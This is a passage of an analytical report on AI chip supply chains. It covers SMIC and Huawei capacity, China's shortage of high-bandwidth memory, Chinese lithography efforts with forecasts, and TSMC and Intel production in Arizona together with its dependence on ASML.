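Other estimates are much lower. Nikkei's sources put Chinese output of such chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers in early 2026, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). They described a target of 100,000 within one to two years, and some spoke of another 500,000 by 2030. The estimates may differ partly because some count factory capacity and others count actual output, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

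Patel and colleagues concluded that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend by the end of 2025. In their baseline, Huawei's accelerators need at most 20,000 wafers a month. At the yields in the table, that many wafers would supply about 1.8 million 910Cs or 6.4 million 950s a year, before packaging losses. Phone companies such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still have TSMC make their processors, so they don't take up SMIC's capacity.

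Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider the shortage of 7 nm capacity a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design. Even if they are right, memory could be scarcer still. Their view may also fit the smaller designers better than Huawei, which is SMIC's largest 7 nm customer.

Huawei may be getting its own chip factories. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year, and two more in 2026. Together, the three plants could exceed SMIC's output at the time from similar lines, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. It was unclear who owned the plants, and Huawei told the Financial Times that it had no plans for its own. Patel and colleagues are confident that Huawei does run factories, through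 a network of related companies. They estimate that its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

There is much less evidence of what these factories produce. In February 2026, Nikkei described one of them, PengXinWei, as a base for development and pilot production. Another, Dongguan Guangmao, was still aiming to make chips more advanced than 10 nm.

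The older foundry group Hua Hong is also moving into 7 nm. Its Huali unit tested the process with help from Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier and planned initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. If the transfer works, restrictions aimed at SMIC alone will be less effective.

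### The dies Huawei obtained from TSMC

Huawei's chip output in 2024 and 2025 is a poor guide to what SMIC could make, because much of the silicon came from TSMC in Taiwan. American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020, but Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC by ordering through front companies. Epoch AI names Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, as the intermediary and puts the value of the wafers at about $500 million. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

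A 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two. Patel and colleagues counted 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and expected 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. The chips from both years would contain about two million dies. The stock of TSMC dies could have supplied nearly all of them, even after substantial packaging losses.

The stock gave SMIC about two years to improve its process while Huawei kept selling accelerators and building a customer base. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by mid-2026, when they thought SMIC would be able to replace it. They estimated that SMIC could already make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that Huawei would not have enough memory to finish them all.

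### Why memory became the tightest limit

Huawei stockpiled memory in the same way. Before the American limits on HBM took effect at the end of 2024, Chinese companies had acquired about 13 million stacks, 11.4 million directly from Samsung. At eight stacks per chip, this was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

Some HBM still reached China afterwards. Patel and colleagues allege that two Asian distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, got around the limit on loose stacks by supplying HBM attached to chips that did nothing. SemiAnalysis believes this route closed after it published the details, though there may be others.

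China had no domestic source ready to replace these imports. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory, with 10% of the market by revenue, but HBM requires additional equipment and skills. An HBM factory has to drill vertical channels through each die, fill them with metal, grind the die thin and bond it to the one below. Losses build up with every layer, so if each layer had a 97% chance of bonding properly, 78% of eight-layer stacks and 69% of twelve-layer stacks would work.

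China's requests to Washington also suggest that it is short of HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials used trade talks in 2025 to ask for looser limits on HBM, but did not ask for restored access to TSMC or to lithography machines. They forecast that without foreign memory Huawei could make only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, although there would be enough dies for more than five million.

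They were right about the shortage but underestimated the number of accelerators. They expected the foreign stacks to run out by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei began 2026 with enough for another 280,000 910Cs. They also dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei uses such memory in the Ascend 950PR, which accounts for half of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output.

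In September 2026, as the shortage pushed up memory costs, Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50%. HBM bought through unofficial channels could cost several times the normal price. Both details come from Reuters reports summarised in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026).

### CXMT's HBM3E and Huawei's own memory

CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's B300, by the end of December 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3, the previous generation. CXMT has sent customers a standard version and another meant to improve yields. Its memory will probably cost more than comparable foreign products.

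This is quick progress for a company that had barely shipped any HBM a year earlier. Raising the yield from 25% to 50% would also double the supply from the same number of wafers.

CXMT seems to have enough money and ordinary production lines. It listed its shares in July 2026, and its market value passed 4 trillion yuan within weeks. SemiAnalysis expected it to process about 257,000 memory wafers a month in 2026 but to use only 30,000 a month for HBM by the end of the year, because it first has to equip lines for drilling and stacking. It can still buy some of the machines for this from Japan, and Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are preparing to do part of the stacking. A smaller company, XMC, also makes HBM. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei.

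Huawei says it has developed its own memory for the 950 series, which seems to mean that it designs the memory and another company makes it. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows memory modules too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks they are more like the low-power memory used in phones, and probably come from CXMT. The 950DT has true HBM, but in four stacks instead of the 910C's eight. Huawei lists versions with 96 and 144 gigabytes. Epoch AI expects the first chips to be the 96-gigabyte version, whose eight-layer stacks CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce.

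### How many accelerators the memory allows

If memory is the scarcest part, a short formula gives the number of accelerators:

accelerators = memory stacks × packaging yield / stacks per chip

Packaging yield is the share of assembled accelerators that work. Take 70%, with eight stacks per chip. The seven million stacks that Samsung shipped to China in December 2024 would be enough for

7,000,000 × 0.7 / 8 = 612,500 accelerators

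SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in the whole of 2026, which gives

2,000,000 × 0.7 / 8 = 175,000 accelerators

One month of imports therefore equaled three and a half years of CXMT's expected production at the 2026 rate. Patel and colleagues forecast 250,000 to 300,000 chips from the same two million stacks, which leaves practically no room for packaging losses.

The other two terms matter less or are easier to change. Increasing the packaging yield from 70% to 90% would raise the lower result to 225,000. Using four stacks per chip, as the 950DT does, would raise it to 350,000, but each chip would have half the memory it would have with eight stacks of the same kind.

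The number of stacks is harder to pin down, because it depends on two quantities that are both changing fast:

stacks = wafers × dies per wafer × yield / dies per stack

An HBM die covers roughly 120 square millimetres, so a wafer holds about 528 of them, enough for 66 eight-layer stacks if none are lost. If 25% of the dies ended up in a working stack, CXMT would make two million stacks a year from an average of 10,000 wafers a month. If it sustained the 30,000 wafers a month planned for the end of 2026 and reached a yield of 30%, it would make 7.1 million a year. At SK hynix's yield, the same wafers would give 16.6 million.

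The gap between two million and seven million is about one year of planned expansion, so a forecast for 2027 could be wrong by a factor of three even if its assumptions are reasonable. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator, so the wafers CXMT starts in December would reach customers in finished accelerators around May.

Dies remain the smaller problem even in the better case. To finish 612,500 accelerators with two dies each and a 70% packaging yield, Huawei would need 1.75 million working dies. At the yields in the earlier table, making them would take about 2,800 wafers a month if the dies are the size of the 950's, or 9,700 if they are the size of the 910C's. SMIC can spare either amount if SemiAnalysis is right about its capacity. If Nikkei's lower figure is right, the larger dies would take up half of China's 7 nm output, and the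 supply of dies could again limit production.

### Goldman Sachs's forecast to 2035

The investment bank Goldman Sachs published a more optimistic forecast in August 2026. It expects the shortfall in China's supply of chips at 7 nm and below to shrink from 92% of demand in 2025 to 34% in 2035. Chinese factories would then supply 410,000 wafers a month against demand for 619,000, according to UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*. Supply would grow by 46% a year and demand by 17%. Caixin's *高盛：未来10年中国先进制程芯片供需缺口缩至34%* (2026) adds that AI servers would drive most of the growth in demand, and that CXMT could meet half of China's demand for DRAM, a type of working memory, in 2028.

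Goldman assumes that SMIC adds 30,000 to 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity every year from 2026 to 2031, and 20,000 a year after that. It also assumes that SMIC's yield rises from 23% in 2026 to 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035.

These assumptions are hard to reconcile with the total. The growth rates imply a supply of only about 10,000 wafers a month in 2025, less than a quarter of SemiAnalysis's figure of 45,000 for SMIC's capacity. The two figures would agree if Goldman counts only the usable share of each wafer, since 23% of 45,000 is about 10,000. But then 410,000 usable wafers in 2035 would require a capacity of nearly 550,000. The planned additions would take SMIC to 425,000 at most, so Hua Hong, Huawei's suppliers and others would have to provide the rest. If Goldman counts every wafer instead, a quarter of the silicon in its 2035 figure would be defective.

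Wafer counts also overstate China's computing power. In Goldman's category, a 7 nm wafer from SMIC counts the same as a far denser one from TSMC, so a 34% shortage of wafers could mean a much larger shortage of computing power.

The forecast depends above all on equipment. Eastmoney's *高盛上调预测：2030年中国芯片业资本开支将达820亿美元* (2026) reports that Goldman expects the Chinese chip industry's capital spending to reach $82 billion in 2030, 79% more than it predicted a year earlier. Goldman also expects Chinese toolmakers to raise their share of the domestic market from 26% in 2025 to 38% in 2028, as they move beyond etching and deposition into harder fields such as inspection and measurement. Foreign companies would still supply 62% of the equipment by value that year, so SMIC could hardly expand at the assumed pace if their governments stopped the sales. Goldman sees lithography as the main obstacle to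 full independence, because Chinese toolmakers are weakest there.

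## China's effort to build its own lithography machines

SMIC prints its 7 nm chips on immersion DUV machines from ASML, and American and Dutch restrictions limit how many more it can buy. Chinese DUV machines would let it expand without foreign permission. Chinese EUV machines would also let it make denser chips with less multipatterning. China started producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026, but its EUV machine is still a laboratory prototype.

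### The first immersion DUV machines

The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* broke the news in July 2026 that China was mass-producing its own deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. Reuters then identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital. Aishengna has taken in engineers from SMEE, for years China's leading lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) describes plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers. Three days after The Information's report, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters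 fab validation* (2026) said that Aishengna had already delivered the first five.

Aishengna's machines can print 28 nm chips with single exposures and 7 nm chips with multipatterning, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). The finest wires in a 28 nm process are about 45 nm wide, close to the 43 nm limit for a single immersion exposure. If these specifications are accurate, the machines can print lines almost as fine as those from ASML's immersion machines, which use the same kind of light.

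Speed, reliability and overlay (how accurately one pattern lands on top of another) matter more, and Aishengna has published no figures for them. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's earlier machine, which SMIC began testing in 2025, to a model ASML introduced in 2008.

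Five machines are very few. ASML supplied 131 immersion systems in 2025, according to fnnews (2026), and China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Twenty would make a real difference if they worked well. Suppose a machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, and a 7 nm wafer needs 50 immersion exposures. One machine can then support

200 × 720 hours × 0.8 / 50 = 2,304 wafers a month

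and 20 machines can support 46,000. That is about as much as SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's entire 7 nm capacity at the end of 2025. At half the speed and half the running time, 20 machines would support only 11,500 wafers. If their overlay is poor, SMIC may not be able to use them for the finest layers at all, though it could give them the coarser layers and free its ASML machines for the rest.

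Most of the machines' parts are Chinese, but some critical ones still come from Japan, which could restrict their export. Delays at Chinese suppliers slowed production in 2026.

Announcements about SMEE's machines warrant caution. In 2023 one of its shareholders posted that SMEE had developed a 28 nm machine, then quickly deleted the post, and no factory is known to have used that machine in production. In November 2026 SMEE said that Chinese suppliers provide over 90% of the key components in its wafer-printing machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That share is much easier to reach on the older types of machine SMEE has sold so far than on an immersion machine.

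### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

A team that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. It generates EUV light, but as of December 2025 it had not produced a working chip, and nobody has reported one since. The government runs the project, with Huawei as coordinator. It wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

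The engineers took parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. They also used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take lithography components apart and put them back together while cameras film their desks. These methods can produce a prototype, but not a steady supply of machines. An ASML EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML has 5,100 suppliers.

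The optics are the prototype's main weakness. ASML's mirrors come from the German company Zeiss and take months to make, and the Chinese team has struggled to obtain anything comparable. Even very good mirrors reflect only about 70% of EUV light. After eleven reflections, about 2% of the light is left to expose the wafer, so the machine needs a very powerful source.

### How source power limits output

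Photoresist needs a certain amount of light energy per square centimetre, so a weaker source means a longer exposure. A machine's speed is roughly

wafers per hour = 3,600 / (E / P + s)

where E is the energy in joules that the source must supply for one wafer, P is the source's power in watts, and s is the time in seconds spent moving and changing wafers. ASML says a 250-watt source supported 125 wafers an hour in 2018, which is 28.8 seconds per wafer. If 5 of those seconds went on handling, an assumption, E is 23.8 × 250 = 5,950 joules. The table applies these values to other sources.

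| Source | Power (watts) | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Langdao Silex, shown in 2026 | 15 | 9 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 100 | 56 |
| ASML, 2018 | 250 | 125 |
| ASML, strongest in industrial use | 600 | 241 |
| ASML, demonstrated | 1,000 | 329 |

The figures for ASML's newer light sources come from *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026). ASML expects the added power to let its machines make up to 50% more chips by 2030, according to *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (CGTN, 2026). Beyond 1,000 watts, handling time and the sensitivity of the photoresist limit output more than the source's power does.

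Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a prototype of its EUV light source in October 2026. Its staff said that 90% of the system was Chinese and that mass production was three to five years away. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) lists the company's specifications as more than 15 watts of EUV light from a 1,000-watt laser and more than 100 hours of continuous operation. The company does not say where it measured the light. If it measured close to the plasma, less than 15 watts may reach the rest of the machine.

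At 15 watts, a machine would be useful for research but not for a factory. Running nonstop, with 14 EUV exposures per wafer, the machine would finish about 460 wafers a month, compared with 6,400 at ASML's 2018 speed.

Downtime is another problem. Each pulse of light destroys a droplet of tin, and the debris gradually dulls the mirror that collects the light. The Japanese company Gigaphoton reported a loss of reflectivity below 0.15% per billion pulses in *High-power LPP-EUV source for semiconductor HVM* (2022). At 50,000 pulses a second, a month of running takes 130 billion pulses, so even at that rate of loss the mirror could lose up to 18% of its reflectivity. Langdao's 100 hours is only a little over four days. The machine slows down as the mirror dulls, then stands idle while technicians clean or replace the mirror.

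South Korean specialists doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks China may publicise prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Another, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, points out that state-funded projects need to show results.

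### A forecast based on ASML's history

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and The Substrate published a joint forecast of when Chinese lithography machines will be in large-scale commercial use, making 7 nm chips with immersion DUV and chips at 5 nm or below with EUV. The forecasters measured how long ASML and its customers took to reach the same stage and added that time to a Chinese starting date. They counted either from the start of development or from the ASML machine that most resembles China's best one today.

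| Machine | Counting from | Early date | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | Start of development | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| Immersion DUV | Best Chinese machine | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| EUV | Start of development | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| EUV | Best Chinese machine | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

In the first row, for example, 2002 is the year SMEE was founded, and 30 years passed between the first DUV research machine in 1988 and TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. For the second row, the forecasters judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be about as good as ASML's 2007 machines. ASML took eight more years to ship a machine suited to 7 nm, and TSMC began 7 nm production three years after that. The forecasters recommend starting from the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, then adjusting for how China's position differs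 from ASML's.

China has several advantages that ASML lacked when it developed EUV machines. Its engineers know which approaches worked, so they can skip failed ones, such as the xenon light source that ASML tried before tin. They can hire ASML's former staff, study its machines and use stolen designs. AI can already help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine. The state is also willing to pay, and its $48 billion chip fund lists lithography among its targets, whereas ASML's suppliers had to expect a profit before they invested.

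Other differences could make China slower. ASML developed EUV with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, the best chipmakers, and SMIC has less experience to offer a toolmaker. China's suppliers of optics and lasers are also weaker than ASML's were. Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could get ASML's, so Chinese toolmakers have lacked the production data they need to improve. That may be changing, because since the end of 2025 the government has required chipmakers that add capacity to buy at least half of the new equipment in China.

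The forecasters don't estimate how many years any of this would add or save. Their ranges are based on the history of a single company, so they are not probabilities. China may progress faster on DUV than that history implies. ASML's customers were not trying to make 7 nm chips in 2007, and they spent part of the 11 years developing earlier chips and processes. SMIC already has a 7 nm process and would only have to adapt it to a new machine. China has no such shortcut for EUV, because no Chinese factory has ever run an EUV process.

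### Whether the July news refutes the forecast

The forecast's earliest dates for DUV, 2032 and 2033, were for large-scale 7 nm production, not a first delivery. Within weeks, some of the press thought the forecast had failed. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, contrasted it with the news that the first machines would ship that year. The forecasters already knew that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng machine and that mass production might begin in 2027.

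The July news barely changes the estimate. If the 2026 machine matches the ASML model of 2008 or 2009, the same reasoning gives 2032 to 2036, compared with 2033 to 2036 before. JP Morgan's analysts similarly wrote that making "a handful" of machines is different from making machines fit for high-volume manufacturing.

SMIC making 7 nm chips in quantity on Aishengna's machines before 2030 would be better evidence against the forecast. Delivering all 20 machines planned for 2027 would be a step toward that, but a factory can accept machines to meet a government quota and barely use them.

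The investment bank UBS was more optimistic about DUV in September. It expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion machines between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS based this partly on a surge in Chinese patents for light sources and lasers. Its forecast is for making the machines in volume. Chipmakers would then need time to get good yields from them at 7 nm, so the two forecasts are closer than they look. Since SMIC already has a 7 nm process, the early 2030s seem at least as likely as the mid-2030s.

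Forecasts for EUV agree more closely. UBS thinks China is unlikely to have an EUV machine within ten years, because China's abilities resemble ASML's in about 2004, some 15 years before EUV chips went into mass production. DIGITIMES reports that UBS and Zeiss put the gap at 10 to 15 years. The 2030 date from Reuters' sources is compatible with these forecasts, since it refers to the prototype's first working chips. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines didn't come out until 2019.

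Chinese factories could therefore have their own DUV machines years before they have EUV. Domestic DUV machines would protect them if foreign governments stopped ASML from selling or servicing its DUV machines in China, but would leave them at roughly the transistor density SMIC can reach now.

### Etching, deposition and the remaining imports

China is much stronger in other kinds of equipment. Its semiconductor industry association says that domestic toolmakers supplied 35% of what Chinese chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Goldman Sachs puts the 2025 share at 26%, so the level is uncertain. By the association's count, the domestic share is above 40% in both etching and deposition, 25% in measurement and 18% in lithography, where most of the machines are for older chips or packaging.

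Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, passed the American company KLA in 2025 to become the fifth-largest in the world by sales. AMEC, known for etching machines, increased its revenue by more than 30% that year. SiCarrier, the Huawei-linked company behind Yuliangsheng, showed about 30 tools in March 2025, covering etching, deposition, measurement and testing. The memory maker YMTC bought about half its equipment from American companies before the United States restricted it in 2022, and it is now moving to factories with mostly Chinese tools.

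Progress in etching and deposition also helps China make finer features with DUV machines, because multipatterning relies heavily on both. But neither can correct a misplaced pattern, so a factory still needs accurate lithography and good measuring tools, the two areas where Chinese suppliers have the smallest share.

Sales figures may also make the industry look stronger than it is, because they count a machine for simple chips the same way as one for 7 nm chips. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design-software company Empyrean jointly called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation. Aishengna, which combines teams from two competitors, fits that request.

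Chinese factories also import materials that a domestic lithography machine would need. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for the main kinds of DUV lithography, according to the AI Futures Project, and have barely begun research on resists for EUV. If Japan cut off the supply, a factory that relied on Japanese photoresist would have to stop printing once its stocks ran out, even if all its machines were Chinese.

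## American chip factories and the European machines they need

American chip factories depend on ASML as much as Chinese ones do, because no American company sells a lithography machine that can print advanced chips. By mid-2026, TSMC and Intel were the two companies making leading-edge logic chips in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware. Both have factories around Phoenix, Arizona, and Intel also has one in Oregon.

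### TSMC's factories in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona factory has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to Taiwan's, according to the City of Phoenix. The head of TSMC Arizona had said that its early yields were about four percentage points higher. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) gives two reasons why this comparison favours Arizona. First, TSMC had already spent more than two years tuning the process in Taiwan. Second, Arizona began mostly with AMD and Apple dies of about 100 square millimetres, while the Taiwanese factory was making Nvidia dies of almost 800, and defects ruin a much larger share of dies that big. Matching Taiwan's yields is still a good result for a new factory.

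| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N4 | 2022 | Late 2024 |
| TSMC N3 | End of 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| TSMC N2 | Late 2025 | By the end of the decade (planned) |
| Intel 18A | None | Late 2025 |
| Intel 14A | None | 2028 (planned) |

The second factory, for 3 nm chips, is behind its original schedule, under which production would have started in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). TSMC told investors in October that it was installing the equipment and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than it had last planned (张, *台积电法说会*). The third factory should receive its first machines in September 2027, and in July TSMC was already preparing the site for a fourth (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). TSMC broke ground on a fifth on 4 December but gave no production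 date (GeekRadar, 2026, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*).

TSMC now plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona. The full plan includes 12 chip factories and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The company will remain centred in Taiwan, where it intends to build 13 plants over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad.

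TSMC's Arizona factory made a profit of just under NT$19 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of more than NT$40 billion, about 3% of TSMC's total, according to *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026). TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had predicted that American chipmaking would be "a very expensive exercise in futility". Costs are still higher than in Taiwan. TSMC expects its overseas factories to take nearly two percentage points off its gross margin in 2026, and three to four points in later years as more of them start up.

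The local supply chain is also thin. Most of TSMC's raw material suppliers had no plant in Arizona at the end of 2025, so the factory relied on shipments from Asia. In Taiwan TSMC runs its own gas systems, but in Arizona it buys gas from the industrial gas company Linde. A fault at Linde's plant in 2025 sent impure gas into the factory and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers.

### Intel's 18A and 14A

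Intel makes laptop and server processors on 18A, its most advanced process. In July, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report that Intel had stopped yields from varying between wafers and was making up to 15,000 wafers a month at both sites. Tom's Hardware expected 18A yields to reach the industry's usual level in early 2027.

Intel has cut the cost of its 18A process by 40%, but its foundry business still lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its projects for outside customers are unfinished (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). Intel also has too few factories, having cancelled plants in three countries and then run out of capacity (James, 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*).

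The next process, 14A, matters more for AI accelerators, because Intel developed it with outside customers in mind. Intel says 14A is on track for high-volume production in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). Its chief financial officer says defects are falling faster than expected (Tom's Hardware, *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*). For now, Intel's factories mainly supply AI servers with the central processors that sit beside the accelerators.

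### How many AI chips Arizona could make

TSMC says only that Arizona will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. The first factory's revenue for the quarter was NT$40 billion, or about $1.26 billion. Assuming TSMC charges $20,000 a wafer, the factory sold roughly 63,000 wafers that quarter, or 21,000 a month.

Arizona's 250,000 wafers a year would have covered more than 60% of what Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon needed for their AI chips in 2025, if the factory had made nothing else. Epoch AI estimates that the industry made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm for chips produced that year, and the 12% that went to those four companies comes to about 400,000.

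But Apple is also a large customer, and expects more than 100 million chips from the factory in 2026. If those chips average 100 square millimetres, they will take about 170,000 wafers. The remaining wafers would be enough for roughly a fifth as many AI dies as were made in 2025. The share could be higher, because some of Apple's chips are smaller than that. The first factory is also limited to chips designed for the 4 nm generation, such as Nvidia's Blackwell. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's latest TPUs and AMD's MI350 need 3 nm, so American production of them has to wait for the second factory.

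TSMC said in 2022 that its first two Arizona factories would together make more than 600,000 wafers a year. Hitendra Chaturvedi, a supply-chain professor at Arizona State University, expects about 100,000 wafers a month from all the Arizona factories if all goes to plan (Morrow 2026, *Arizona chip production lags behind global output as US trade deficit climbs*). That would be three times what the four designers used in 2025. AI companies will need far more by the time those factories open, but Arizona could plausibly supply a substantial minority of the world's AI dies in the early 2030s.

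### Packaging in Taiwan

Those dies must still be packaged to become finished accelerators. The first GB300 chips from Arizona came off the line in July 2026 and were then flown to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). All of TSMC's CoWoS lines, which join processors to high-bandwidth memory, are there. CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that TSMC does almost all of the world's advanced AI packaging, and that this has made the United States more dependent on Taiwan. A blockade of the island would therefore stop production of Nvidia's main accelerators even if every Arizona factory kept running.

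Chip packaging in the United States should begin in about 2028. TSMC started early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, and Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reports that two such plants should be operating by 2028. The American packaging company Amkor expects to start production at a nearby campus that year. It has signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026), and Nvidia is paying it $1.5 billion in advance to expand (Stanciuc, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, 2026). In September, Amkor raised its planned investment to $12 billion and nearly tripled the planned cleanroom space to 93,000 square metres.

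Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico. It could take some of this work earlier, but chip designers would have to adapt their accelerators to Intel's method. The memory would still come mostly from South Korea.

### What the factories buy from Europe

Every American factory that makes chips at these nodes needs ASML's EUV machines. ASML sold 48 in 2025 for about €11.6 billion, or roughly €240 million each, and has sold more than 300 in all. Customers usually order 12 to 18 months ahead, and installation takes several more months.

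TSMC doesn't publish the number of EUV machines in Arizona, but the wafer targets allow an estimate. Suppose each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and each machine averages 150 exposures an hour, including downtime. The 100,000 wafers a month that Chaturvedi expects would then require

100,000 × 20 / (150 × 720 hours) = 19 machines

Nineteen machines would cost about €4.6 billion, a small part of the $265 billion that TSMC plans to spend. ASML makes that many in about five months. TSMC could easily afford to pay another supplier twice the price, but there is no other supplier.

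Intel also bought ASML's first High-NA machine, which began arriving in Oregon at the end of 2023. High-NA machines use the same light as other EUV machines but have larger optics, with a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. By the formula for line width, this reduces the narrowest line from 12 nm to 7 nm, so a factory can print some layers in one exposure instead of two or more. Each machine weighs about 150 tonnes and costs around $380 million. Intel plans to use them for 14A but has kept a version of the process that works with ordinary EUV. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt High-NA until 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough.

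ASML itself assembles parts from other companies, and some of those have no substitute either.

| Company | Country | What it supplies | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | EUV machines | None |
| Zeiss SMT | Germany | Mirrors for EUV machines | None |
| Trumpf | Germany | Lasers that turn tin into EUV-emitting plasma | None in production |
| ASM International | Netherlands | Machines that deposit films one atomic layer at a time | Tokyo Electron, Lam Research and others |
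| BESI | Netherlands | Machines that place and bond dies during packaging | ASMPT and others |

ASML is hard to bypass because of its hold on its suppliers. It owns 24.9% of Zeiss SMT, which works only for ASML, and its contracts bar core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, according to the AI Futures Project. An American company trying to build its own EUV machine could not simply order the mirrors from Zeiss.

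ASM International and BESI are important but easier to replace. In TSMC's N2 and Intel's 18A processes, the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon, and atomic layer deposition is the best way to coat the narrow spaces between them evenly. ASM International has more than half of that market. A factory could switch to a competitor's machine, but its engineers would have to retune the process and prove that yields hold, which can take a year or more. BESI leads in hybrid bonding, which joins dies copper to copper, without solder. AMD's accelerators use this method, but Nvidia's current ones don't need it. Applied Materials, the American toolmaker, bought 9% of BESI in 2025 and develops bonding equipment with it.

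### What ASML buys from the United States

ASML could not build an EUV machine without its American plants. Its San Diego unit, formerly Cymer, makes the light source. Its plant in Wilton, Connecticut, makes modules that hold and move the mask. In California, ASML also develops software that corrects masks for distortions in printing.

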